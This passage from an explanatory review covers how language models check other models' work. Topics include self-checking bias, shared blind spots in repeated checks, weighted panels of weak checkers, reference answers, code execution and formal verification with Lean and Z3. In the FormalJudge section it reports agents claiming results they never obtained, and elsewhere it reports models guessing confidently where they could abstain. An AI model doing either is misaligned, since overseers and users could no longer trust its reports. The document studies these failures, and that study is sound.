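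The instructions may encourage this kind of approval. The standard prompt tells the checker to accept reasoning that is logically sound and internally consistent, and the reasoning for a false answer can be both. A stricter prompt tells it to challenge any claim that relies on facts it can't verify. On GPQA, Haiku accepted 77% of Sonnet's answers with the standard prompt and 65% with the stricter one, and the accuracy of the accepted answers rose from 84.2% to 89.9%.

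A checker can also miss an error because it would make the same one itself. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions.

### When the checker misreads the task

A checker can know all the relevant facts and still test the work against the wrong requirement. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system in which a model first lists what the finished work must satisfy, using the task description but not the producer's account of what it did. Further model calls propose the checks, run them and review the evidence. An ordinary program then combines the results into a verdict. If every check that could run passed but a necessary check was unavailable, the verdict is "partial", which amounts to an abstention.

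To find out which errors a stronger model would fix, the researchers ran the system with GPT-5.6 Luna and then with the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra in every role. They chose cases they already knew Luna had gotten wrong. One task was to rank documents by their similarity to a query, using a specified model and software version, and save the fifth-ranked document to a file.

In one attempt, the producer computed the ranking incorrectly and saved the wrong document. Luna assumed the producer's ranking was correct, found that the saved document matched it, and approved the work. Terra rated the work "partial".

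However, Terra had not found the mistake. Its list of checks covered the contents of the record and the file, but not whether the ranking was right. Its verdict was "partial" only because the evidence for one check was unavailable. If that check had also passed, the verdict would apparently have been an approval under the system's rules. Terra was more careful than Luna about what it claimed, but it abstained partly because the record was incomplete.

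The second attempt at this task was correct, but its record was damaged and no longer showed the software's version number. Luna rejected the work because it took the missing number as proof that the producer had used the wrong version. Terra recognised that the missing number didn't prove this, sent the check back for revision, and approved the work on other evidence.

Changing the model did not fix two further errors. Both Luna and Terra approved a faulty database recovery after comparing its contents with the wrong standard, the database that the producer itself had repaired. Both also rejected a valid video-processing program because it imported a standard Python module, "sys". The task named only three other packages, and the models read that clause more strictly than its author meant it.

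The researchers selected these cases by hand, and both improvements come from a single task, so they don't show how often a stronger checker helps. A larger test with Luna suggests that misreadings matter. It covered 36 tasks on which the producer had both passing and failing attempts, and the system ranked a passing attempt first on 30. Of the six failures, two came from checking work against the producer's own output, two from reading a requirement too literally, and two from being unable to run the decisive checks.

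### Which errors a stronger checker catches

A stronger checker helps most with errors in a difficult argument, such as an Olympiad proof, and with false claims about a specialized subject. A larger model is more likely to have the information needed to detect a false claim, though its size matters less if the user supplies a source.

Contradictions and claims that conflict with a supplied source are easier to check. A small model can catch many of them in a short text, although the weakest of the six models that Park and colleagues tested still missed 30% of contradictions and half of the invented details. Strong producers make fewer contradictions, so the errors that a small checker catches best become a smaller share of all errors as producers improve.

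Whether a checker catches omissions seems to depend more on its instructions than on the model. Defining the kinds of error raised detection by 48 points, while the best and worst of the six models differed by 38. This probably doesn't hold for a missing case in a hard proof, because the checker has to understand the mathematics to know which cases exist.

In the few cases that Sun and colleagues examined, catching a misread task depended less on the checker's capability than catching any other kind of error. A checker can't use knowledge of chemistry or programming to work out whether "use these three packages" also rules out Python's standard modules, but the person who set the task can settle that in one sentence.

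### Approving, rejecting or abstaining

A checker that can't detect an error can still avoid approving it by abstaining. More capable models have not always been better at this. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reworking information, such as sorting a list of drugs. Each response was classed as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

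Larger models and those trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers. But they also gave sensible-looking wrong answers much more often than early models, which had often avoided the question. People asked to check the answers frequently missed these errors on difficult questions. The early models were not necessarily more cautious, because "avoidant" also included text that simply wandered off the subject. However, nobody would mistake such text for an answer.

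Later work suggests that this trend is not an inevitable result of capability. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute much of it to how benchmarks are scored. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. OpenAI's later GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors, yet scored slightly lower on accuracy.

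The remedy they propose is to state in the question itself how errors and abstentions will count. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and abstaining earns nothing. A model that is right with probability P expects to score P − L(1 − P) if it answers, which is positive only when

$$P > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses 19 points, the threshold is 95%. When the scoring was stated this way, GPT-5-mini did better than o4-mini.

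The same calculation applies to a checker deciding whether to approve. Approving an illegal driving schedule does far more harm than approving a clumsy sentence, so the checker needs to be much more confident before it approves a schedule. The answers that Haiku accepted on Humanity's Last Exam were right so rarely that approving them would lose points on average even if a wrong approval lost only a fifth as many points as a correct one gained. Scoring a checker on the share of its verdicts that are right also rewards guessing, as it does for a producer, because "unknown" never counts as right.

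More reasoning does not reliably fix this. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested leading models on 20 sets of questions, many of which lacked the necessary evidence, contained a false assumption or had no agreed answer. The models often gave a definite answer anyway, and training them to reason made them worse at abstaining even though it improved their accuracy on answerable questions. Carefully written standing instructions helped, but the researchers doubt that instructions alone will make models abstain reliably.

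A checker can abstain on only part of the work. If it has the coach company's terms but not the rules on driving hours, it can check the departure times, the cancellation period and the total price, and report that it could not confirm the driver's hours. Someone at the school then needs to check only those hours instead of the whole plan.

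## Can a model check its own work, and can several weak checkers replace a strong one?

A user without a strong checker can ask the model that did the work to check it again, or have several small models check it and vote. Both options are cheap, but an extra check helps only if it catches errors that earlier checks missed.

### Checking one's own answers

Lu and colleagues found that checking helps more in logic and mathematics than in factual recall. They also compared different choices of checker, using 37 models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek lines. Models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (for example, a large Llama 3 checking a small one), and answers from models in a different family. The checker read the problem and the answer, wrote out its reasoning, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

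Self-checking gave the smallest verification gain, and models that solved more problems did not gain more from it. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. The last stage of training, which turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions and reasons, made Qwen3 models much better at solving problems but also made them accept more of their own errors.

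Lu and colleagues suggest that a checker favours solutions that resemble its own. To test this, they converted each solution into a list of numbers, using a method that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and measured how similar two models' solutions were on average. Across 108 pairings of models from different families, checkers accepted more wrong answers and the verification gain was smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike.

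They also suspect that some models already check their work before answering. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If these phrases mark real checks, the remaining errors are ones the model has already missed once. But a search for phrases can't distinguish a real check from one that has almost no influence on the answer.

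The comparison is also uneven, because one of the strongest models judges a strong producer when it checks itself but many weaker ones when it checks other families. Zhou and colleagues found that strong producers' errors are harder to detect whichever model does the checking, so part of the apparent bias may come from the producer's strength. The similarity result has the same weakness, because two models that both solve most problems will tend to write similar solutions. In the Olympiad proofs that Pandit and colleagues collected, Claude Sonnet 4 was better at catching its own errors than those of the two stronger producers.

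A fairer test keeps the errors fixed and changes only whose work they appear to be. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, cites such a test of 14 open models by Ken Tsui. On average, the models left 64.5% of errors uncorrected in their own output, but caught the same errors when somebody else presented them. This suggests that a model does favour its own work, and that pasting an answer into a new conversation as another person's may help. It won't help with errors that come from missing knowledge.

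### When a second look does harm

*SIEVE* (Kim, ICML 2026) tested six small models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 2 to 31 billion parameters. A simple self-check didn't improve any model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell by 15.5 percentage points, and some other models had smaller drops that could be due to chance. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the Gemma models appeared to gain from self-checking, but this could also be chance.

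A self-check can lower accuracy if the model replaces correct answers that it wrongly rejects. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 problems right, then rejects 20% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones, and half of its second attempts are right. On average, it spoils nine correct answers and repairs 2.5 wrong ones, so its accuracy drops to 83.5%. This is more likely on easy tasks, where the model has many correct answers to spoil and few errors to repair.

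Some small models reject many of their own correct answers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested two Gemma 3 models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Each model judged 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers of its own. The 1-billion-parameter model accepted only 32% of the correct ones. Overall, 51% of its verdicts were right, which implies that it rejected 70% of the incorrect answers. Its approval therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only 1.07. The 4-billion-parameter model accepted 52% of its correct answers, and its approval multiplied the odds by 1.24.

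In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues found that smaller models struggle to revise their own programs. In *Entrospect*, Yan, Lin and colleagues report that a standard method of asking a model to reflect and revise does not reliably improve answers from models with 10 billion parameters or fewer.

A stronger outside checker is not always reliable either. Kim gave the small models' answers to Gemini 3 Flash Preview, using the same prompt each time. Depending on which model wrote the answers, Gemini rejected between 0% and 14.4% of the correct GSM8K answers, and it accepted up to 89.5% of the wrong answers from a Gemma model. The 89.5% figure may be based on few answers, because a model that rarely fails gives the checker few wrong answers to judge.

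Training can improve self-checking. After a round of self-training, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model accepted 62% of its correct puzzle answers, and 72% of its verdicts were right. Its approval now multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about 3.4. The 1-billion-parameter model improved much less. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models only to judge their own solutions and found that they improved at solving problems about as much as models trained to solve them, with much shorter reasoning. The training that Lu and colleagues studied made self-checking worse, so the effect may depend on whether training rewards answers or verdicts.

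### A model that graded its own Olympiad proofs

Huang and Yang (2025) had much more success with self-checking in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. They built a system that uses one model for every role, and ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 in turn on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The model writes a proof, then reviews and improves it. Under a separate prompt, the same model then acts as a strict grader, which must examine every step and report problems without fixing them. The grader distinguishes critical errors, such as a false statement or an invalid inference, from gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the argument is incomplete. The model revises the proof in response to this report, and the grader reads the new version. The system accepts a proof only if it passes five times,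 and gives up if serious faults remain.

The system solved five of the six problems with each of the three models. An outside group, MathArena, had scored the same models at 21% to 38% when each wrote 32 solutions per problem and picked its own best one. Picking the best solution is also self-checking, so self-checking alone didn't produce the improvement. MathArena later ran the system with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a contest for university students. The system scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone. This is stronger evidence because an outside group ran the test and the contest took place after the code was public.

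Several differences may explain why this worked when simple self-checks on arithmetic did not. One is how much reasoning the problems need. Gemini could write at most 32,768 tokens (fragments of text) of reasoning per request, and nearly always used them all on its first attempt. Each new step let it write up to 32,768 more, so some of the improvement may come from finishing the work rather than checking it. A school arithmetic problem takes only a few lines, so a model can usually finish it on the first attempt.

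The grader's report also identifies which step failed, so the producer can repair that step, whereas a verdict of "incorrect" alone would force it to start again. A mistaken objection in the report does less harm than a mistaken verdict, because the producer can keep its argument and explain it more clearly. These models also usually failed on their first attempt, so they had few correct proofs to spoil, and they were far more capable than the models in Kim's study.

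Huang and Yang did not test these explanations by removing one part of the system at a time, and they did not measure the grader's recognition and detection rates. They say from experience that the grader seldom misses a critical error and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it did miss. The value of the five passes depends on whether that is true.

### How much five passes are worth

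Repeating a check will eventually catch errors that the checker misses at random, but it may never catch errors that the checker misses because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Han models this by giving each wrong answer its own probability α of passing one check. The share of wrong answers that survive k checks is then the average of α^k. If the checks were independent, the share would be (average α)^k, which is smaller unless α is the same for every wrong answer.

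Suppose 80% of wrong answers pass each check with probability 0.2, and the other 20% always pass. The share that survives k checks is

$$0.8 \times 0.2^k + 0.2$$

One check lets through 36% of the wrong answers, and about 20% get through all five. If the five checks were independent, only 0.36^5, or 0.6%, would get through. The table also shows the precision when half of all answers are correct before checking, first for checks that never reject a correct answer and then for checks that each reject 10% of the correct answers at random.

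| Checks passed | Wrong answers left, independent checks | Wrong answers left, shared blind spot | Precision with blind spot | Precision if checks also reject correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 73.5% | 71.4% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 23.2% | 81.2% | 77.7% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 20.6% | 82.9% | 77.9% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 20.0% | 83.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 20.0% | 83.3% | 63.5% |

Extra checks become less useful because the checker has already missed the errors that reach them. The first check rejects 64% of the wrong answers. More than half of the remaining wrong answers contain errors the checker cannot detect, so the second check rejects only 36% of them, and the third rejects only 11% of what is left.

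Han proves that this limits what repeated checks can achieve. If a share s of wrong answers always passes, approvals can multiply the odds that an answer is correct by at most 1/s, no matter how many there are. Here s is 0.2, so the odds can rise from 1:1 to at most 5:1, a precision of 83.3%.

More checks can lower precision. In the last column, precision peaks at three checks because each further round removes some correct answers while all the invisible errors remain. Han gives a similar example in which the checker accepts, on average, 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. In that example, precision peaks at 78.7% after five checks and drops to 62.3% after twenty.

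Han tested the theory only on simulated data, but it fits Park and colleagues' finding that repeated calls to the same checker missed mostly the same omissions.

A developer can look for such a problem by running the checker twice on wrong answers from the producer it will check in practice, because errors from another source may be easier to catch. In the worked example, 23% of the wrong answers would pass both checks, compared with 13% if the checks were independent. The ceiling is much harder to measure. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per answer could barely distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, although enough further checks would catch the 97% errors.

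### Weighting 33 weak checkers

Different checkers may miss different errors, which is a reason to combine several instead of repeating one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines checkers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 checkers with up to 72 billion parameters scored every answer. Some checkers were language models asked for a verdict, and others were reward models, which are trained to score the quality of an answer. "Weak" here means prone to mistakes rather than small, since some checkers were as large as the Llama model.

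Weaver converts the checkers' scores into votes to accept or reject, drops the least reliable checkers, and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. It then picks the answer most likely to be correct. Measuring each checker's accuracy normally requires an answer key for many questions. Weaver uses a key for only 1% of the questions, to estimate the share of answers that are correct, and infers each checker's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others.

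Three checkers are enough to show how this works. Let J be a checker's recognition rate plus its detection rate minus 1, so that J is 0 for a checker that provides no information and 1 for a perfect one. Let C₁₂ be the share of answers that checkers 1 and 2 both accept, minus the share they would both accept if their verdicts were unrelated. If the two checkers make their mistakes independently, C₁₂ equals p(1−p)J₁J₂. The same holds for the other two pairs, so

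$$J_1^2=\frac{C_{12}\,C_{13}}{p(1-p)\,C_{23}}$$

Suppose half the answers are correct, and C₁₂ = 0.06, C₁₃ = 0.03 and C₂₃ = 0.02. Then J₁ is 0.6 if checker 1 is better than chance. If checker 1 also accepts half of all answers, its recognition and detection rates are both 0.8. Weaver fits equations of this kind for all pairs of checkers at once.

The method can give badly wrong estimates if the checkers share mistakes. Suppose checkers 2 and 3 are copies of one weak model that always give the same verdict, with recognition and detection rates of 0.6. C₂₃ is then 0.25, while C₁₂ and C₁₃ are each 0.03. The equations give J₁ as 0.12 and rate both copies as perfect, because the method treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Different models won't agree this completely, and a larger group limits the influence of any one pair, but shared mistakes still bias the estimates in the same direction.

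The table gives average accuracy over four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions.

| Method | Answers per question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, first answer | 1 | 68.4% |
| Self-checking | 100 | 68.2% |
| Plain average of ten top-ranked reward models | 100 | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 100 | 72.2% |
| Highest-ranked reward model | 100 | 72.7% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini, first answer | 1 | 86.7% |
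| Weaver | 100 | 87.7% |
| Perfect checker | 100 | 91.9% |

(The self-checking figure is the mean of the four scores that Saad-Falcon and colleagues print. They give the average as 66.9%, which doesn't match those scores.)

Weaver, which weights and combines several weak checkers, closed most of the accuracy gap between choosing the most common answer and using a perfect checker. A plain average of ten reward models did worse than the highest-ranked one alone, so adding checkers without weighting them can lower accuracy. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers and no checker had more than 8 billion parameters, Weaver reached 70.0% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for choosing the most common answer. That is slightly better than a single answer from the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

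These results show that 100 attempts and many weak checkers can match a stronger model at producing answers. Because o3-mini answered the questions itself instead of choosing among Llama's 100 answers, the results don't show that weak checkers can replace a stronger checker. Weaver also can't succeed unless at least one of the 100 answers is correct, and on very hard problems there may be few or no correct answers.

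In one variant of Weaver, Saad-Falcon and colleagues group questions by the share of answers that are correct and learn separate weights for each group. A user without an answer key would have to estimate that share, so the results may overstate how well this variant works in ordinary use.

Running dozens of checkers on every answer takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy. They trained it on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, so it may do worse on other kinds of questions.

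### Nine judges and about two votes

Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that Weaver's gains shrank as they added more checkers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard questions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, states that nine frontier judges are worth about two independent votes. That figure comes from an experiment on short classification tasks in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Kohli asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each pair was the one that most of 100 people chose.

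For every pair of models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the models always err together. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation φ among k judges into a number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

On the main set of 1,000 sentence pairs, the correlation φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6. In every other test of the full panel, the nine judges were equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent votes, including one test where they chose the better of two answers to a request.

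On a yes-or-no question, adding a second, equally accurate judge doesn't improve accuracy if a coin toss settles disagreements, even when the two votes are independent. On the main set, Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time by majority vote, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. On a second set of sentence pairs, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. A panel can still help a user who doesn't know which judge is best, since the average judge on the main set scored about 67.5%, or 4.5 points below the panel.

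Agreement among the judges was weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it appeared. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

Some of these errors are debatable, because people disagreed about many of the sentences and a minority reading can be reasonable. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli warns that the correlation may be different when models review code or longer text. The figure also comes from one panel, which included older models such as GPT-4o, so it may not hold for other panels.

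Kohli found that models from the same company had only slightly more correlated errors than models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This can be consistent with the finding by Lu and colleagues that checkers from another family are more useful, because Lu and colleagues compared checkers with producers, while Kohli compared checkers with each other. A checker from another family may avoid favouring its own solution and still share many of the other checkers' mistakes. Part of the advantage that Lu and colleagues found may also come from the weaker producers in their cross-family pairings.

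Researchers disagree about how much a panel can gain from better ways of combining its judges' verdicts, and Gupta and Joshi count this as an open disagreement. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and found that the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. *CARE*, another study presented at ICML in 2026, models judges' shared preferences, such as a liking for long answers, separately from answer quality. If one judge favours long answers more than another, comparing their scores can help remove that preference. Kohli argues that such methods face the same limit but did not test *CARE*'s method.

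Weaver's much better results are compatible with Kohli's. Its checkers chose among 100 answers, so they could succeed by recognising one good answer even if they misjudged many others. They included both reward models and language models asked for a verdict, which may have made their errors less alike. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation between nine judges would make them worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. Han recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence instead of adding more checks of the same kind. Since using models from different companies made little difference on Kohli's tasks, new evidence may be the better choice. For example, a test that runs a program can expose an error that all nine models would miss when reading it.

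## What lets a small model check work it could not have done?

A short program can go through all 36 pairs in the primes problem and count the 26 whose sum is even. A model that writes and runs it can tell that GPT-4o's answer of 25 is wrong without noticing that GPT-4o left out the pair (2, 2). The model must still turn the question into a program correctly, but here that takes less insight than finding the gap in a fluent argument.

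Running code can make work easier for a small model to check. A user can also provide a correct answer for comparison, split the work into smaller claims, or have a stronger model point out possible faults. With any of these aids, the small model still has to make some judgments itself, and it can get them wrong.

### A correct answer to compare with

In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues measured how much a reference answer helps a model grade answers. They took 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from the benchmark MT-Bench and worked with finance experts to write 160 more about business. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts graded each answer. Five of the models then graded the same answers in three ways: with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with a reference that a person had written or corrected.

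The table shows how well three of these checkers picked the correct answer from pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The scores are Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. If the correct answer comes first in half the pairs, kappa is twice the accuracy minus 1, so a score of 0.30 means the checker was right about 65% of the time.

| Checker | Could it answer the question itself? | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
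|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, Phi-4 did no better than guessing when checking answers to questions it couldn't answer itself. A human reference raised its accuracy to about 88%, and raised that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B from about 60% to 82%. A checker's own answer could not replace the human reference, because it was wrong on these questions.

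Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a weak checker with good references can agree with experts more closely than a strong one that relies on its own answers. In grading single answers, Qwen2.5-7B with human references scored 0.54 on questions it could answer and 0.56 on those it couldn't, while GPT-4o with its own references scored 0.52 and 0.13. But in comparing pairs of answers, GPT-4o scored higher on the questions it could answer, 0.86 to 0.78. The small model's advantage therefore comes almost entirely from questions that the strong model gets wrong.

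The reference has to be correct, because a slightly wrong one can be worse than none. MT-Bench came with reference answers by GPT-4, and researchers found that 15 of the 40 they examined were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got 0, and explained that the three points lie on a line. The correct area is 3. When Krumdick and colleagues deliberately supplied wrong references, checkers rejected many correct answers, but reference answers written for a different question did not have this effect.

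Reference answers written by GPT-4o worked about as well as human-written ones when people had confirmed that they were correct. A person can therefore check one model answer and use it as the reference for grading many others, although the researchers warn that references from a model may strengthen that model's preference for its own work.

A checker can still make mistakes when it has a correct reference, because it has to compare two texts. Qwen2.5-7B chose wrongly in almost a fifth of the pairs on questions it couldn't answer, and some checkers wrongly classed an answer as agreeing with the reference. The comparison is also harder for programs and essays, because there are many good ways to write them.

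#### Reference solutions for new problems

In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) use official solutions to create new problems from 1,051 that were set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for university students. To test whether models can transfer a method, they change a problem's setting and answer but keep the plan of its official solution. Their system splits that solution into linked claims, labels each with the method behind it, changes one of the starting objects, and carries the change through to a new answer.

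Five copies of OpenAI's o3 then judge each new problem and its solution. The system accepts the problem only if all five approve it in two consecutive rounds, and repairs it after a disagreement, for up to 15 rounds. Hao and colleagues argue that this is reliable because the judges only check a given proof against a known answer, which is easier than solving the problem.

That argument is stronger for the original problems than for the new ones, whose "known" answers come from the same system. One of the originals asks for the best proportions of a buoy with a conical part at each end. The new version has a single cone, and the answer is that the ratio x of height to radius is about 1.552, the solution of

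$$15x^3-32x^2+96x-128=0$$

A checker can confirm with one line of arithmetic that 1.552 solves this equation. To confirm that the equation is right for the new buoy, the checker has to work out which surfaces count towards the painted area and then follow the derivation.

Hao and colleagues also calculate that if each judge is wrong at most 4% of the time, a flawed problem has less than a one in ten billion chance of getting through. But this assumes the ten verdicts are independent, and they all come from the same model, o3. The researchers checked a tenth of the accepted problems by hand, which is a better safeguard because people are less likely to miss the same flaws as o3.

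### Running a calculation or looking up a fact

Small models can fail at checks that look trivial. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) asked Llama-3.2-1B, a model with one billion parameters, to check sums of three to ten three-digit numbers. Its accuracy fell as the sums got longer, but most of that drop disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the addition and ran it.

T1 uses this to choose among many solutions to a problem. In one example, Toulouse has twice as many sheep as Charleston, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. The small model's solution gives a total of 250. When the model checks this solution without tools, it calls every step correct. In T1, the model writes code for the calculation, the code returns 260, and the model discards the solution. A reward model then scores the solutions that remain. The same small model is trained separately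 to write, check and score solutions, but larger models supplied the training examples.

Adding the code check raised accuracy on MATH500, a set of harder competition-style problems, by 5.2 percentage points with a one-billion-parameter reward model and by 4.0 points with an eight-billion-parameter one. The small reward model with the code check did better than the larger one without it. The gains were smaller on the school arithmetic of GSM8K, at 2.7 and 1.5 points.

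Kang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why tools help. According to the theorem, the amount of training data a model must memorise without a tool grows with the cube of the largest number it has to add, while a model with a tool needs to memorise none. But adding digit by digit requires only a small table of sums, so the theorem has little bearing on a model that has learned a general method. The experiment with longer and longer sums is better evidence that this model hadn't learned one reliably.

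Code can confirm that a calculation was done correctly, but not that it was the right calculation to do. Suppose a solution misreads the problem and gives Toulouse twice as many sheep as Seattle. The total becomes 20 + 80 + 40 = 140, and a program that repeats these steps also returns 140. To catch the mistake, the checker has to write its program from the question, which requires understanding the question as well as a producer would. This may be why T1 helped most in algebra, number theory and counting problems, while accuracy fell in geometry and on the hardest level of MATH500. T1 also can't recover a correct solution that the code check wrongly discards.

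The same approach works for facts if the tool is a search engine. Kang and colleagues had the one-billion-parameter model check answers to exam questions against three Wikipedia articles found by keyword search. They then replaced the articles with passages GPT-4o wrote for each question. The table shows the accuracy of the chosen answer.

| Subject | Reward model alone | With Wikipedia articles | With passages by GPT-4o |
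|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 31.1% | 34.1% | 43.0% |
| Economics | 40.0% | 44.7% | 44.7% |
| History | 27.3% | 32.7% | 38.7% |

In health and history, better passages helped more than the search itself did. The small model could evidently use a relevant passage, but a simple search often didn't find one. The GPT-4o figures are an upper limit because a passage written for a question may nearly give away the answer.

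### Leaving the logic to a program

A proof assistant such as Lean uses fixed rules to check every step of a proof written in its formal notation, and it rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The result doesn't depend on the proof's length or the strength of the model that wrote it. A small model that couldn't follow the argument can still check it by running Lean and reading the result.

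The checker still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what the user meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that a shop's income never falls below its costs. They write "income − costs ≥ 0" and declare both amounts to be natural numbers, which are whole numbers from 0 upwards. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 3 − 5 is 0 and the statement is true of every shop, including one that loses money. Lean correctly accepts the proof, but the proof doesn't show that the shop covers its costs. Reading one statement takes far less work than reading a long proof, but the checker needs to know Lean's definitions as well as the subject.

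In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) apply formal checking to agents' work. A language model breaks the user's request into conditions and extracts the relevant facts from the record of what the agent did. Where the record has fields for prices or dates, an ordinary program reads them directly. The system then writes the conditions in Dafny, a language for writing programs whose properties can be proved, and the logic solver Z3 checks whether the facts satisfy the conditions.

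In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and adds that if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that leaves on 15 March and arrives on 16 March, and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The system extracts five facts:

- there is a flight;
- the total cost is $750;
- the budget is $800;
- the flight arrives on 16 March;
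- the hotel stay starts on 15 March.

The solver finds that 750 is within 800, but that the hotel stay starts too early, and it rejects the trip.

The example itself contains a mistranslation. The user asked for a stay that starts on the day of arrival, but the formal condition only requires the hotel date to be no earlier than the arrival date. A booking from 18 March would satisfy it and leave the traveller without a room for two nights. Z3 would accept that trip without making a logical error. It also could not detect an error in extracting the facts. If $300 were the price per night, the three nights would cost $900, but the solver would still compare $750 with the budget.

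Zhou, Sheng and colleagues compared FormalJudge with simpler ways of using the same checker, Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, averaged over agents built on seven models.

| Method | Safe use of tools | Travel, food and shop orders | Reports of results the agent never obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model reads the record and judges it | 60% | 66% | 65% |
| The model reads a well-organised record | 65% | 67% | 74% |
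| The model writes and runs Python checks | 66% | 70% | 75% |
| FormalJudge | 76% | 75% | 94% |

The FormalJudge paper concludes that models can find individual facts but struggle to combine them, and that the Z3 solver removes this difficulty. The results only partly support this. Orders have the most interlocking conditions, yet FormalJudge's gain over the unaided model was smallest there, at 9 points. The gain was largest, at 28 points, for reports of results the agent never obtained, where the checker mainly has to look for evidence of each result in the record. Once the facts are fixed, Python can compare two numbers, such as 750 and 800, as reliably as Z3 can. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the model answer specific questions instead of giving one overall judgment.

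This would also explain how well Qwen2.5-7B did on the reports of results that agents had not obtained. Used in this way, it judged 72-billion-parameter agents with over 90% accuracy, while models that judged the same agents directly scored between 62% and 71%. A 7-billion-parameter model can look for a file in a record even if it couldn't have done the work that the file should contain.

All of these figures measure agreement with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which each judged every record three times. No person labelled the records. A mistake all three models share would count as the right answer, and in the table Claude Opus 4.5 is partly graded against its own votes.

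### Checking a result in parts

FormalJudge relies on decomposition, splitting a result into claims small enough for the checker to judge one at a time. Judging a small claim requires less context, and the checker is less likely to adopt the producer's view of the problem. The checker can also use a different tool for each claim, such as a program to check a sum or a search to check a date.

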